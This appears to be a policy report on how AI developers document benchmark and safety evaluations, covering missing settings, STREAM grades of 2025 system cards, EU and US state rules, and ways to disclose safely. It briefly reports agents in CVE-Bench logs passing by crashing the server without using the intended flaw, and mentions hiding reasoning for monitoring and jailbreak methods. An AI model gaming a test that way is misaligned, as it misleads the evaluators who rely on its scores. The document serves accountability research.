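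Readers can rarely make up for missing settings by checking a second source. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the whole collection, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Three organizations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Chance can't produce a gap that large on 500 problems, so the organizations must have done something differently, but nobody can tell what without their settings.

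### What an empty field means

An empty field shows that a detail is missing from the collection, but the evaluator may still have published it. The collection includes converted output from three harnesses, scores scraped from leaderboards, and records that people contribute. If a developer gave its output limit in a footnote and a leaderboard copied only the score, the audit would count the limit as missing. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is incomplete and that the results it lacks probably differ systematically from the ones it has.

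For example, one record in the audit covers a run by the company Writer, in which the model Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond. The record includes the harness and its version (wasp 0.3.0), the dataset and the time of the run, but the section for generation settings is empty. Writer may have published those settings elsewhere or not at all, and the audit treats both cases the same way.

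In the audit, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of 28 documentation fields filled. The fields depend heavily on a descriptive card, which a separate program had written for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, the 64 with a card scored 93% for documentation and the rest scored 11%. The low median therefore mostly reflects missing cards and is weak evidence that the benchmarks' creators documented them badly.

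The 100% figures for agent tests also look suspicious, because some agent benchmarks do publish limits. Terminal-Bench, for example, gives its time limit per task. When a field is empty in every record, the most likely explanation is that nobody collected it.

The comparison between developers and third parties could have a similar bias. Independent evaluators may submit harness output more often, and a converter fills in the settings from that output automatically. Someone who copies a developer's score from an announcement has to find the settings and add them by hand. For a model such as GPT-6 Astra, an empty temperature field can be correct.

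Mistakes in matching names could inflate the disagreements between sources. In samples of 200 names, the researchers found that their software had correctly identified 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. They cite "Llama 3.2", which scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to the evaluator Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two scores may well be for different models.

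Someone could settle much of this by checking the developers' original documents for a random 50 of the 180 pairs. If none of the 50 stated the temperature and output limit, the share of all 180 that did would very probably be below 6%. Until then, the audit is good evidence that people who look up scores in public collections seldom find the settings, but weaker evidence about how much developers disclose.

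### Three system cards from 2025

Reed and colleagues avoided the copying problem by reading the developers' own documents. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. These reports were among the most detailed then available, so the results probably make the industry look better than it is. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison.

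The researchers graded each chemical or biological benchmark against STREAM, the reporting standard for such tests. STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. For example, one set applies if people graded the answers and another if a model did. A report partly satisfied a criterion if it contained all the minimum details STREAM lists, and fully satisfied it if it also contained all or most of the details needed for full credit.

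Two researchers graded most of the tests independently, but for lack of time only one did the first grading of the Gemini report. All three researchers then reviewed every judgment together and took a majority vote when they couldn't agree. They sent their grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they were not neutral about its value, but they published their reasons for the grades.

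| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | ProtocolQA with written answers | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Laboratory biology questions (its highest count) | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge questions (its highest count) | 5 of 19 |

The companies left out different information. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about problems in laboratory work. Google gave labeled confidence intervals for its result but no score for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' score without labeled intervals. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each partly satisfied by at least one report for at least one test. Each company could therefore have improved its report a good deal by copying its rivals' reporting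 practices.

None of the reports satisfied the other seven criteria for any test. Reed and colleagues single out three of these:

- an example question from the test
- full details of how the developer elicited the model's best performance
- the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion about risk

Elicitation matters most for a re-run because it covers the prompts, the scaffold, the sampling and the computing power. The overall counts are a poor guide to whether a re-run is possible, because a report can gain credit for its human baseline and discussion of risk without publishing any prompts.

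OpenAI's VCT results show how a small choice of method can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1, using a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. An outsider who followed the recommended method would have scored o3 15 points lower than OpenAI did, and would have found an improvement over o1 that OpenAI's version did not show. OpenAI stated that it had used the single-answer format, so a careful reader could have worked out why the scores differed. The company had also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one.

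Anthropic's report had a more basic gap. One of its tests for Claude Opus 4 was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, including steps toward making them. The report didn't show whether the questions asked for facts, reasoning or plans, so readers couldn't tell what a score meant. With only 33 questions, chance can also noticeably affect the score. A score of 50% would have a standard error of almost 9 percentage points.

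### Evidence from later reports

The three system cards are now well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time. OpenAI's September 2026 notes on GPT-6 Astra show progress but still leave a gap. For the hacking test ExploitBench, OpenAI discloses that it turned off the production safeguards, a detail STREAM asks for, but not which effort level produced the score or whether the run used the public API. This is one test from one company, so it can't establish whether reports in general are becoming more detailed.

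The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers more developers but has a narrower scope, comparing eight companies' reports with the EU's rules on elicitation. Besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it includes xAI and four companies that have released downloadable models (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). It lists details that companies reported, including flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 results in some tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both would help an outsider re-run the tests, but the outsider would still need the prompts and tools used.

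Outsiders need a developer's test settings to re-run its evaluations, even when they can download the model's weights. If DeepSeek doesn't describe how it ran a safety test on its model R1, an outsider with a copy of R1 can run a test with the same name but can't tell whether the settings match.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any other law to requiring a record good enough for a re-run. It requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or help with making biological weapons. The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) sets out one way to meet that requirement.

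Companies don't have to sign the Code. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that they have an incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show its compliance another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules applied to new models from August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026. The Commission's powers include demanding information, getting access to models and recalling them.

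Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to make their risk evaluations reproducible. The European Commission defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same input data, techniques, code and conditions, so that other researchers can validate the results or improve on them. The requirement covers the full risk assessment a company carries out before releasing a model, but not the quicker checks it runs during development.

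The definition would suit any outsider who wanted to repeat a test, but the Code is much looser about proof. It gives three examples of how a company can show that an evaluation is reproducible:

- Independent third parties review the evaluation or reproduce its results.
- The company securely gives the EU's AI Office enough of the test data, the code, the methods, the computing environment and the elicitation techniques.
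- The company uses publicly available APIs, tools and technical standards.

A company can rely on any of these, so one that ran its test with Inspect through a public API could argue that it had met the requirement, even if it never disclosed its prompts or the commit. This reading is generous, since the definition refers to the same code and conditions, but the wording doesn't clearly rule it out.

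### What the AI Office receives

By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a Model Report, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding systemic risk and describe how the signatory ran and scored each evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare across model versions and settings.

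The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. STREAM asks for only one example, and none of the three system cards met that requirement. For an agent, a sample can be the whole sequence of its actions.

Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but they will often miss an uncommon fault. In CAISI's logs from CVE-Bench, 4.8% of attempts succeeded by crashing the server without using the intended flaw. Five random samples from those logs would have a 22% chance of including at least one such attempt, and an official would need 61 samples for a 95% chance. If the AI Office asks for more samples, the company must supply a "sufficiently large number". The company must also include any particular run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but it can do so only if it has noticed the run.

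Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release and give it to the AI Office on request. Developers often retire models within two years, so the records may long outlast the models. They could help an official explain an old result, but the rule doesn't require the company to keep the model running for a new test.

The public gets much less than the AI Office. A signatory has to publish a summary of its Model Report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary if it considers the model no riskier than one that has already been through the process. The AI Office can't freely pass on the rest,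 because the Act's confidentiality rules cover what companies send it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code.

Independent evaluators can get more than the public does. Signatories must normally let qualified outside evaluators test the model, and the European Commission sets out what those evaluators need. This includes, where appropriate, the system prompt, the test sets, past results and a version of the model with few safeguards. They also need enough computing power for re-runs, and 20 business days is usually a suitable period. An evaluator with all this could repeat a developer's test even if the model had no public ID. But the Code doesn't require outside evaluators to repeat the developer's own tests. A company can also go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

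A re-run that contradicted a developer's result could have legal consequences. Signatories must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that new developments have made its risk assessment materially inaccurate. The update must include a changelog and reach the AI Office within five business days of being approved. An outsider who found a serious error would have reason to report it to the company and the AI Office, but would first need enough detail to run the test.

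### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own methods of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. For evaluations, the law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, but it doesn't require test records.

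The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that lawmakers replaced much of the act's original text with text from California's law. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The New York act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before or when they release such a model, all developers must publish a short report with basic facts such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

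The act doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. A developer could write that it had tested the model's ability to help make a biological weapon, that the result was below its threshold, and that an outside company had reviewed the work. Those three statements would cover the assessment, the result and the third party's role without even identifying the benchmark.

Developers can also redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers then at least know that the information exists. But the rule covers only what a developer wrote in the report and then took out, so a developer that never mentioned its prompts or harness does not have to note their absence or keep a record of them under this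 rule.

The table shows how much of a safety evaluation's record each set of rules would bring out:

| Part of the record | To the EU AI Office | To the public in the EU | To the public in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | All relevant results | High-level description, if necessary | Summary |
| Scoring method | Description | Not required | Not required |
| Prompts, tools and effort | Description of the elicitation | Not required | Not required |
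| Inputs and outputs | At least five random samples per evaluation, more on request | Not required | Not required |
| Code and environment | One way to show reproducibility | Not required | Not required |

New York's act could still help outsiders. It requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a developer promised in its framework to publish the settings and item-level results of every safety evaluation, the state could enforce that promise. But developers write their own frameworks, and the risk of a penalty gives them a reason to promise less.

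The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If NIST or an international body adopted a strong standard for evaluation records, a developer would have to address it, though it might not have to adopt every part.

The act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An outsider's re-run could produce evidence of such a statement, but the act creates no right for private parties to sue over violations, so the outsider would have to persuade the attorney general to take action.

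None of these rules covers the scores developers use to promote a model. The EU Code addresses systemic risk, and the state laws address catastrophic risk. OpenAI's score of 25.2% for o3 on FrontierMath measured mathematical ability, so the rules probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to explain it.

### The lost requirement to make tests replicable

Lawmakers in both states have considered a stronger rule. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar requirement. Developers would not have had to publish these records, but they would have had to keep them, so an auditor or a court could have asked for them years later.

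New York dropped the requirement. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. The amendment, which became law on March 27, 2026, replaced the entire original article with a new one whose transparency and reporting duties don't mention replication.

Many of the other changes were less drastic. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts. But the replication requirement was probably the most valuable part of the bill for someone who wants to re-run a test, because it was the only part that set a standard for how detailed the records had to be.

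Outside evaluators have no legal right to fill the gap. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the act leaves their involvement almost entirely up to developers. The transparency rules require a developer to describe how it uses third parties and how much they took part in its assessments, but set no minimum, so a developer could apparently report that they took no part.

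California may have more room to ask for detail. Ziosi and colleagues say the state still has to decide how much detail developers' frameworks should contain, and they argue that it needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. But a framework describes a company's general methods, so a more detailed one wouldn't necessarily include the settings and logs of a particular test.

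### Proposals to override the state laws

Federal law could displace the state rules before they have much effect. In December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order that sought to take control of AI regulation from the states, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) recounts. New York still enacted its law and amended it three months later.

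Congress could go further by passing a statute that overrides state law, which lawyers call preemption. Members of both chambers have worked on one:

- In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law instead.
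- In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

Both were drafts, and in November Ziosi and colleagues still treated California's law as an experiment that could inform future federal policy. The House draft's ban would probably cover much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both laws regulate companies based on the models they train. Outsiders would lose little that they could use to re-run evaluations, because the state laws give them only summaries. The effect on evaluation records would depend on whether the federal disclosure rules required more than summaries. The Senate draft could create a stronger need for evaluation records, because a government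 that wanted to block a model would need test results it could defend if the developer challenged them.

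## Why developers withhold details and what can replace them

Outsiders depend on what each company chooses to publish, because the laws don't require developers to disclose most of an evaluation's record. The fullest explanations for withholding details come from the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. These explanations mostly concern safety tests, so critics have had to infer some of the reasons developers withhold details of other evaluations.

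### Dangerous content in tests

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (Frontier Model Forum, March 2025) warns of "information and attention hazards" in reports on biology tests. An information hazard is knowledge that helps someone cause harm, such as a laboratory technique. An attention hazard points people toward a threat they might not have considered.

A question about making a virus more dangerous may reveal little, but the reference answer, or a capable model's full reply, could work as instructions. The same is true of chemistry tests, and of hacking tests, where the log of a successful attempt can contain a working attack. Methods for getting past a model's refusals are also sensitive because users could try them on the released model. ISED Canada warns that publishing everything about such a test would amount to a "step-by-step adversarial playbook".

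The danger usually lies in particular passages, though, and a developer can remove those. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a question asking for a protocol to enhance a pathogen. They black out the pathogen and the trait but keep the four things an answer must cover. They replace the protocol in the sample answer with a note that it had four steps and ran to about 600 words. Nobody could re-run the test from this redacted version, but a reader can see roughly how demanding the test is.

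The risk of revealing dangerous content also can't explain why developers withhold details of harmless tests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting the full methods and results of evaluations that use public benchmarks, even in biology, so a member company would struggle to argue that a mathematics benchmark needs more secrecy.

### Contamination of test items

Contamination is a reason to withhold test items, their answers and any log that quotes them. ISED Canada recommends that evaluators never share a benchmark in full. It adds that withholding a few items isn't enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar questions and train on those.

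Keeping a test private protects it from ending up in other companies' training data, but it could still end up in the developer's own. The same company holds the questions and trains the model, so outsiders have to trust that it kept the questions out of training. ISED Canada considers impartial third parties well suited to holding private test items.

Contamination gives no reason to withhold settings, or a list of the item numbers that the model passed, since neither reveals a question.

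### Rivals training on outputs and reasoning

When OpenAI announced its model o1 in September 2024, it hid the chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers, from users. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. For monitoring, OpenAI wanted to look for signs of manipulation in the reasoning, which works only if it hasn't trained that text to look acceptable. It didn't want to show users text without that training. The company acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.

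OpenAI didn't explain what it meant by competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took it to mean stopping other companies from training on the reasoning.

Developers now give that reason openly. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) describes reasoning text as a prime target that companies typically obscure. Published the same day, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop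 Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced plans in April 2026 to share information about such copying.

Publishing a model's final answers to a test would add little to what rivals can already collect. Epoch AI's 16 runs of GPQA Diamond produce 3,168 answers per model, about 0.02% of the exchanges Anthropic counted, and anyone with an account can buy similar answers. In a commentary on trade secrets, LawAI, which studies law and AI, writes that distillers get the kind of output a legitimate user could get, but that the case would be different if they obtained full private reasoning, agent traces or token probabilities.

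Agent logs are harder to release than a model's answers to quiz questions because a single log can run to more than 100,000 tokens and shows how the model plans and uses tools. The Frontier Model Forum expects people who try to copy models to target these skills, among others. The Forum also warns about prompts that make a model explain how it grades other models' answers. A developer could publish a model grader's verdicts without its explanations, but that would make grading mistakes harder for outsiders to spot.

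None of this applies to the settings, because nobody can train a model on a harness version or a number of runs.

### Secret prompts and scaffolds

An August 2025 Frontier Model Forum report on third-party assessments says that perfect reproducibility may be infeasible if a test relies on "company-sensitive IP" or on infrastructure the company can't securely share. This is a plausible reason to withhold a scaffold. Scaffolds can move scores by more than ten points, and a competitor that obtained the code could use it immediately. This would hurt the developer even if every task in the test were harmless.

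The companies and their advisers don't fully agree on how much to withhold. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on biology tests would limit details of scaffolding and fine-tuning to trusted networks, mainly because of the risk of misuse. A footnote says that many experts wanted these details made public, but that there wasn't enough consensus to recommend it. As a compromise, a developer could publish how many hours it spent improving the model's performance, or general principles such as the use of tools. Outsiders could then judge the developer's effort, but they couldn't repeat the test.

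Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) proposes the more useful compromise of releasing the code that turns test inputs into prompts, instead of the whole repository. An outsider could then send the model the same questions in the same form, though re-running an agent test would still require the tools and the rule for ending an attempt.

A developer can also run its model in an open scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, and publish that score beside the one from its private scaffold. If the model scores 58% in the open scaffold and 66% in the private one, outsiders can check the 58% themselves. They have to trust the developer about the other 8 points, but they know how much of the higher score depends on the private scaffold.

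Reed and colleagues compared three system cards and found that each included useful details the other two left out, which gives another reason for doubt. The companies' methods differ, so one company's openness doesn't prove that another has nothing to protect. But if a competitor publishes the same kind of detail without obvious harm, a developer should be able to explain why its case is different.

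### Security, legal risk and deadlines

The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to give outside assessors only the information they need and to protect model weights and training data. Someone who re-runs a test through an API doesn't need the weights or the training data.

Security is a stronger reason for withholding a specific way to break a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum would keep such a method private until the developer has fixed the weakness or a set period has passed, and suggests 12 months as an example. The model may no longer be available by then. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, was available for only a year. Publishing the method late would let outsiders study it and the original outputs, but they might not be able to repeat the test.

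Legal risk is mostly an inferred reason for withholding evaluation records. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, told NIST that requiring detailed documentation of training datasets could breach licenses and expose companies to more lawsuits. The argument could extend to evaluations, because a precise record makes it easier to prove that a developer's claim was misleading. But the same record would help an honest developer show that it had acted reasonably, which is a defense under New York's act. Copyright is a more concrete obstacle, and it led Epoch AI to withhold its logs for one mathematics test.

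The Frontier Model Forum points out that comprehensive replication takes a lot of time and computing power, but an outsider who re-runs a public model would normally supply both. Reporting the settings takes the developer little work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own reporting criteria and found that many took only a few sentences.

Logs take more work to publish because someone has to check them first. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 480 records in the Northlight example, checking that single evaluation would take 80 hours. A developer in a hurry to launch could reasonably publish the settings on launch day and the logs a month later.

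Critics also suspect that developers report vaguely to make their results look better, a motive developers have no incentive to admit. McCaslin and colleagues warn that evaluators can choose whichever scoring method gives the more favorable score. Meta's Llama 4 announcement shows how much a reader can miss when a developer describes its model vaguely. But developers also leave out details because they are rushed, so an omission alone is weak evidence that they meant to hide something.

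### The case for withholding basic settings

A developer can disclose the snapshot name, harness version, temperature and number of runs in a footnote. The best case for withholding any of these is for the name of an unreleased model, which could reveal a product plan or direct attackers to a model that is unusually good at producing harmful information. The Frontier Model Forum makes an exception to its advice on naming models because of the risk of attack, but it would still name a model that is already public so that outside security experts can help fix the problem.

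Even when the exception applies, the developer can use an internal label with a timestamp. McCaslin and colleagues give the invented example "Apex 2.7-pre".

Developers have little reason to keep a harness version secret. Security teams sometimes avoid disclosing which software they run because an old version may have known flaws, but a test harness doesn't have to be reachable from the internet, and the developer has probably updated it by the time the report appears. If the harness is private, the developer can publish the commit hash, which reveals nothing about the code but still shows whether two results used the same version.

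Some settings could reveal how much a score cost. Suppose a developer reports a majority vote over 64 answers of up to 100,000 tokens each, from a model that costs $10 per million output tokens. Readers could calculate that each question cost up to $64, and the developer might not want customers to know its headline score was so expensive. For an unreleased model, these numbers could also help rivals estimate how efficient the model is. But customers who don't know about the majority vote may expect the same accuracy from a single answer.

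OpenAI has published scores for different ways of sampling and choosing answers before. On a 2024 mathematics competition, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring model ranked 1,000 answers. OpenAI gave these numbers in the post where it explained why it was hiding the model's reasoning, but it described the computing power only as the maximum setting.

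Outsiders can infer almost nothing about cost from the temperature alone, and users can't change it on many new models. The main reason a developer might want to hide the number of runs is that it ran the test only once, or ran it many times and chose the best result, and readers need to know if it did either.

The people who reviewed STREAM don't seem to have found these details too sensitive either. McCaslin and colleagues changed or removed criteria that reviewers flagged as potentially sensitive, but they kept the model version, temperature and number of runs. However, the temperature and number of runs count only toward full credit, so a report can meet STREAM's minimum without them. ISED Canada devotes a section to what evaluators should withhold, but still asks for the model version, temperature and prompts.

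### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

If a developer has a good reason to withhold something from the public, it may still be able to show it to someone else. The Frontier Model Forum proposes three levels of disclosure for biology tests:

| Tier | Who receives the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Models tested, general methods, an example question, main findings; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
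| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed methods, full threat models, scaffolding and fine-tuning |
| 3 | The developer and others who need the information to act on a risk, such as government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

A developer first assigns each piece of information to a disclosure tier based on its type, then considers whether the evaluation's result should change that tier. For example, it would normally publish the model's name, but might withhold it if the evaluation had revealed a serious weakness that attackers could exploit.

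An outsider could get nearly everything needed to re-run a public benchmark. For a private one, the public would see the general method and main findings, and would have to trust the developer and its chosen network about the rest. The tiers don't mention harness versions, temperatures or logs, so a developer could treat them as detailed methods and keep them in Tier 2, even though the reasons for secrecy barely apply to harness versions and temperatures.

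Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because there should be less to hide. Developers would then be most open about the results that outsiders most need to check, since a mistaken claim could lead a company to release a dangerous model. The Forum reports this view but hasn't made it a rule. It called the tiers preliminary, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, contains no revised version.

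### Statements by independent reviewers

STREAM (McCaslin et al.) lets a developer leave sensitive details out of its system card if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, for review. The third party writes a statement, and the developer includes it in its report. Scorers then don't penalize the omission.

The statement's value depends on what the reviewer did. A reviewer who only read the prompts can confirm only that they exist. One who also read a random sample of logs could say whether the model refused many questions or the tools kept crashing. One who re-ran 50 items could say whether the score was roughly right. The statement should therefore list what the reviewer saw, checked, and asked for but didn't get.

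The Frontier Model Forum notes that a review on paper can't catch errors that appear only when a test runs. Princeton's researchers, for example, discovered from their logs that a scaffold for TAU-bench had put test items in the prompt.

Readers also have to trust that the developer showed the reviewer the files it actually used. If the system card and the reviewer's statement list the same hashes for the prompts and the code, the developer can't later substitute different files without someone noticing. But it could still have used other files in the original run, unless the log records the same hashes.

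The Forum describes outside assessment as a young field with few qualified assessors and no technical standards for the most important tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety and security claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside checks than consumer products or company accounts.

### Held-back items and published hashes

If a test's questions aren't dangerous to publish, a developer can release some and keep the rest private. Suppose it randomly splits 200 questions in half and publishes one half. Outsiders can run the public half to check the harness, the settings and the grading. The developer, or preferably an independent body, runs both halves on each new model.

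If a later model scores 80% on the public half and 65% on the private half, contamination is a likely cause. With 100 questions in each half, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The comparison works only if the halves are equally difficult, so the split should be random.

Publishing half the questions may reveal too much, given ISED Canada's warning about similar questions generated from public ones. But a small public portion makes a poor check. If the developer published 20 of the 200 questions, and 14% of results typically changed between runs by chance, two single runs would have to differ by about 16 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Repeated runs would make smaller differences detectable, but outsiders would still learn nothing directly about the other 180 questions.

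Hashes let a developer commit to those private questions without revealing them. Morla and colleagues did this for AgentFairBench, their test of bias in AI agents. They published a shortened hash of each private question, a hash of the whole file, the number of questions, the mix of subjects and difficulty, and the rules for writing the questions. If someone replaced a question after seeing a model's score, its hash would no longer match the published one.

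A third party can confirm only part of this without seeing an item, though the researchers say it can confirm all of it. Nobody can tell a question's subject or difficulty from its hash, so someone with access to the file has to recompute the hashes and count the items of each type. Without that access, the public can confirm only that the published hashes haven't changed since a certain date.

Morla and colleagues acknowledge that hashes also can't show that the questions are good. They asked one practitioner in each of the three fields to review every profile, and the reviewers agreed with 40 of the 48 difficulty labels. They also put a rare string of characters, called a canary, in every private item. If a model from a company that never had access to the items can reproduce the string, the items have probably leaked.

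Morla and colleagues' leaderboard shows how far its maintainers have checked each score. For a verified score, the maintainers run the model on the private items themselves. For a "trace-only" score, they recalculate the result from saved outputs, which can't rule out that the model trained on the test. A self-reported score has had neither check. Every score in the paper, including those from the team's own runs, is self-reported, so the system hasn't yet produced a verified result.

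### Redacted and sampled logs

A developer that can't release all its logs can release a redacted sample. As in an audit of private logs, someone else should pick the sample after the developer has published the hashes. The developer then removes dangerous passages, private questions and reasoning text, and marks each cut with its length and reason. It can still publish the pass or fail result for every item.

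In the Northlight example, checking 50 of the 480 records would take about eight hours instead of 80. If 24 of the records had the same fault, a random sample of 50 would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. If only five had it, the chance would fall to about 42%. A sample of this size is therefore likely to catch common problems, such as replies cut off at the output limit, but it can't rule out a few undeserved passes.

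Without the reasoning text, outsiders often can't judge an agent's intent. The developer could let a reviewer read, but not copy, the full reasoning for the doubtful cases.

Readers have to trust the developer's reasons for each cut. A developer could label an embarrassing passage as dangerous, and a reader would see only that 300 words were missing, but an auditor could later check the complete record against its hash.

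### Supervised runs in a secure environment

If the model, the scaffold and the questions are all private, the only way to repeat the test is to let someone do it under the developer's security rules. OpenAI's hacking test of GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards is an example. A supervised run could work as follows:

1. The assessor signs a confidentiality agreement and shows that it can handle the material safely.
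2. Both sides agree on the items, the settings, the number of runs and how close the scores have to be.
3. The developer loads the stored model on its own secure computers, and the assessor compares the hash of the weights with the one from the original test.
4. The assessor starts the runs, watches them and grades a sample of the outputs.
5. The questions, prompts and outputs stay inside. The assessor leaves with the scores, the results for each item and a written account that the developer may check only for dangerous or secret details.

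According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors seldom repeat a whole set of tests. They more often replicate results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold that would change the company's decision. The Forum also says replication often reveals subtle problems, such as mistakes in the original code or a score that depends heavily on the wording of a prompt.

Letting an outside assessor repeat the test is the strongest substitute, because the assessor doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of it. There is still room for doubt, since the developer controls the computers and the software that displays the hash. The assessor may also get a slightly different model from the one the developer tested. The Forum says that replication may require a near-identical version and complete documentation, which are often difficult to provide. The public has only the assessor's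 word, so it matters who paid for the work and whether the assessor could have published an unfavorable result.

### Costs and substitutes for each element

Revealing its scaffold or its model's reasoning would mostly harm the developer itself, so it has an incentive to overstate that harm. Revealing an answer that could help someone make a weapon would harm the public, and an independent body may be better placed than the developer to judge that risk.

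| Element | Cost of disclosure | Who bears it | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot name, released model | Almost none | Developer | None needed |
| Name of an unreleased model | May reveal product plans or point attackers to a weak model | Developer, public | Internal label with a timestamp |
| Harness version | Almost none | Developer | Commit hash, if the harness is private |
| Temperature, effort and token limits | May reveal how expensive a score was | Developer | None needed for a public model; otherwise a reviewer's statement |
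| Number of runs and score of each | May make the result look less impressive | Developer | None needed |
| Pass or fail result for each item | Almost none if the questions stay private | Developer | None needed |
| Prompts and scaffold | Rivals can copy them; some prompts defeat safeguards | Developer, public | Code that builds the prompts, a second score in an open scaffold, or a reviewer's statement |
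| Ordinary private test items | Contamination | Everyone who relies on the test | A public portion, with hashes of the rest |
| Dangerous items and answers | Could help someone cause serious harm | Public | A redacted example and a supervised run |
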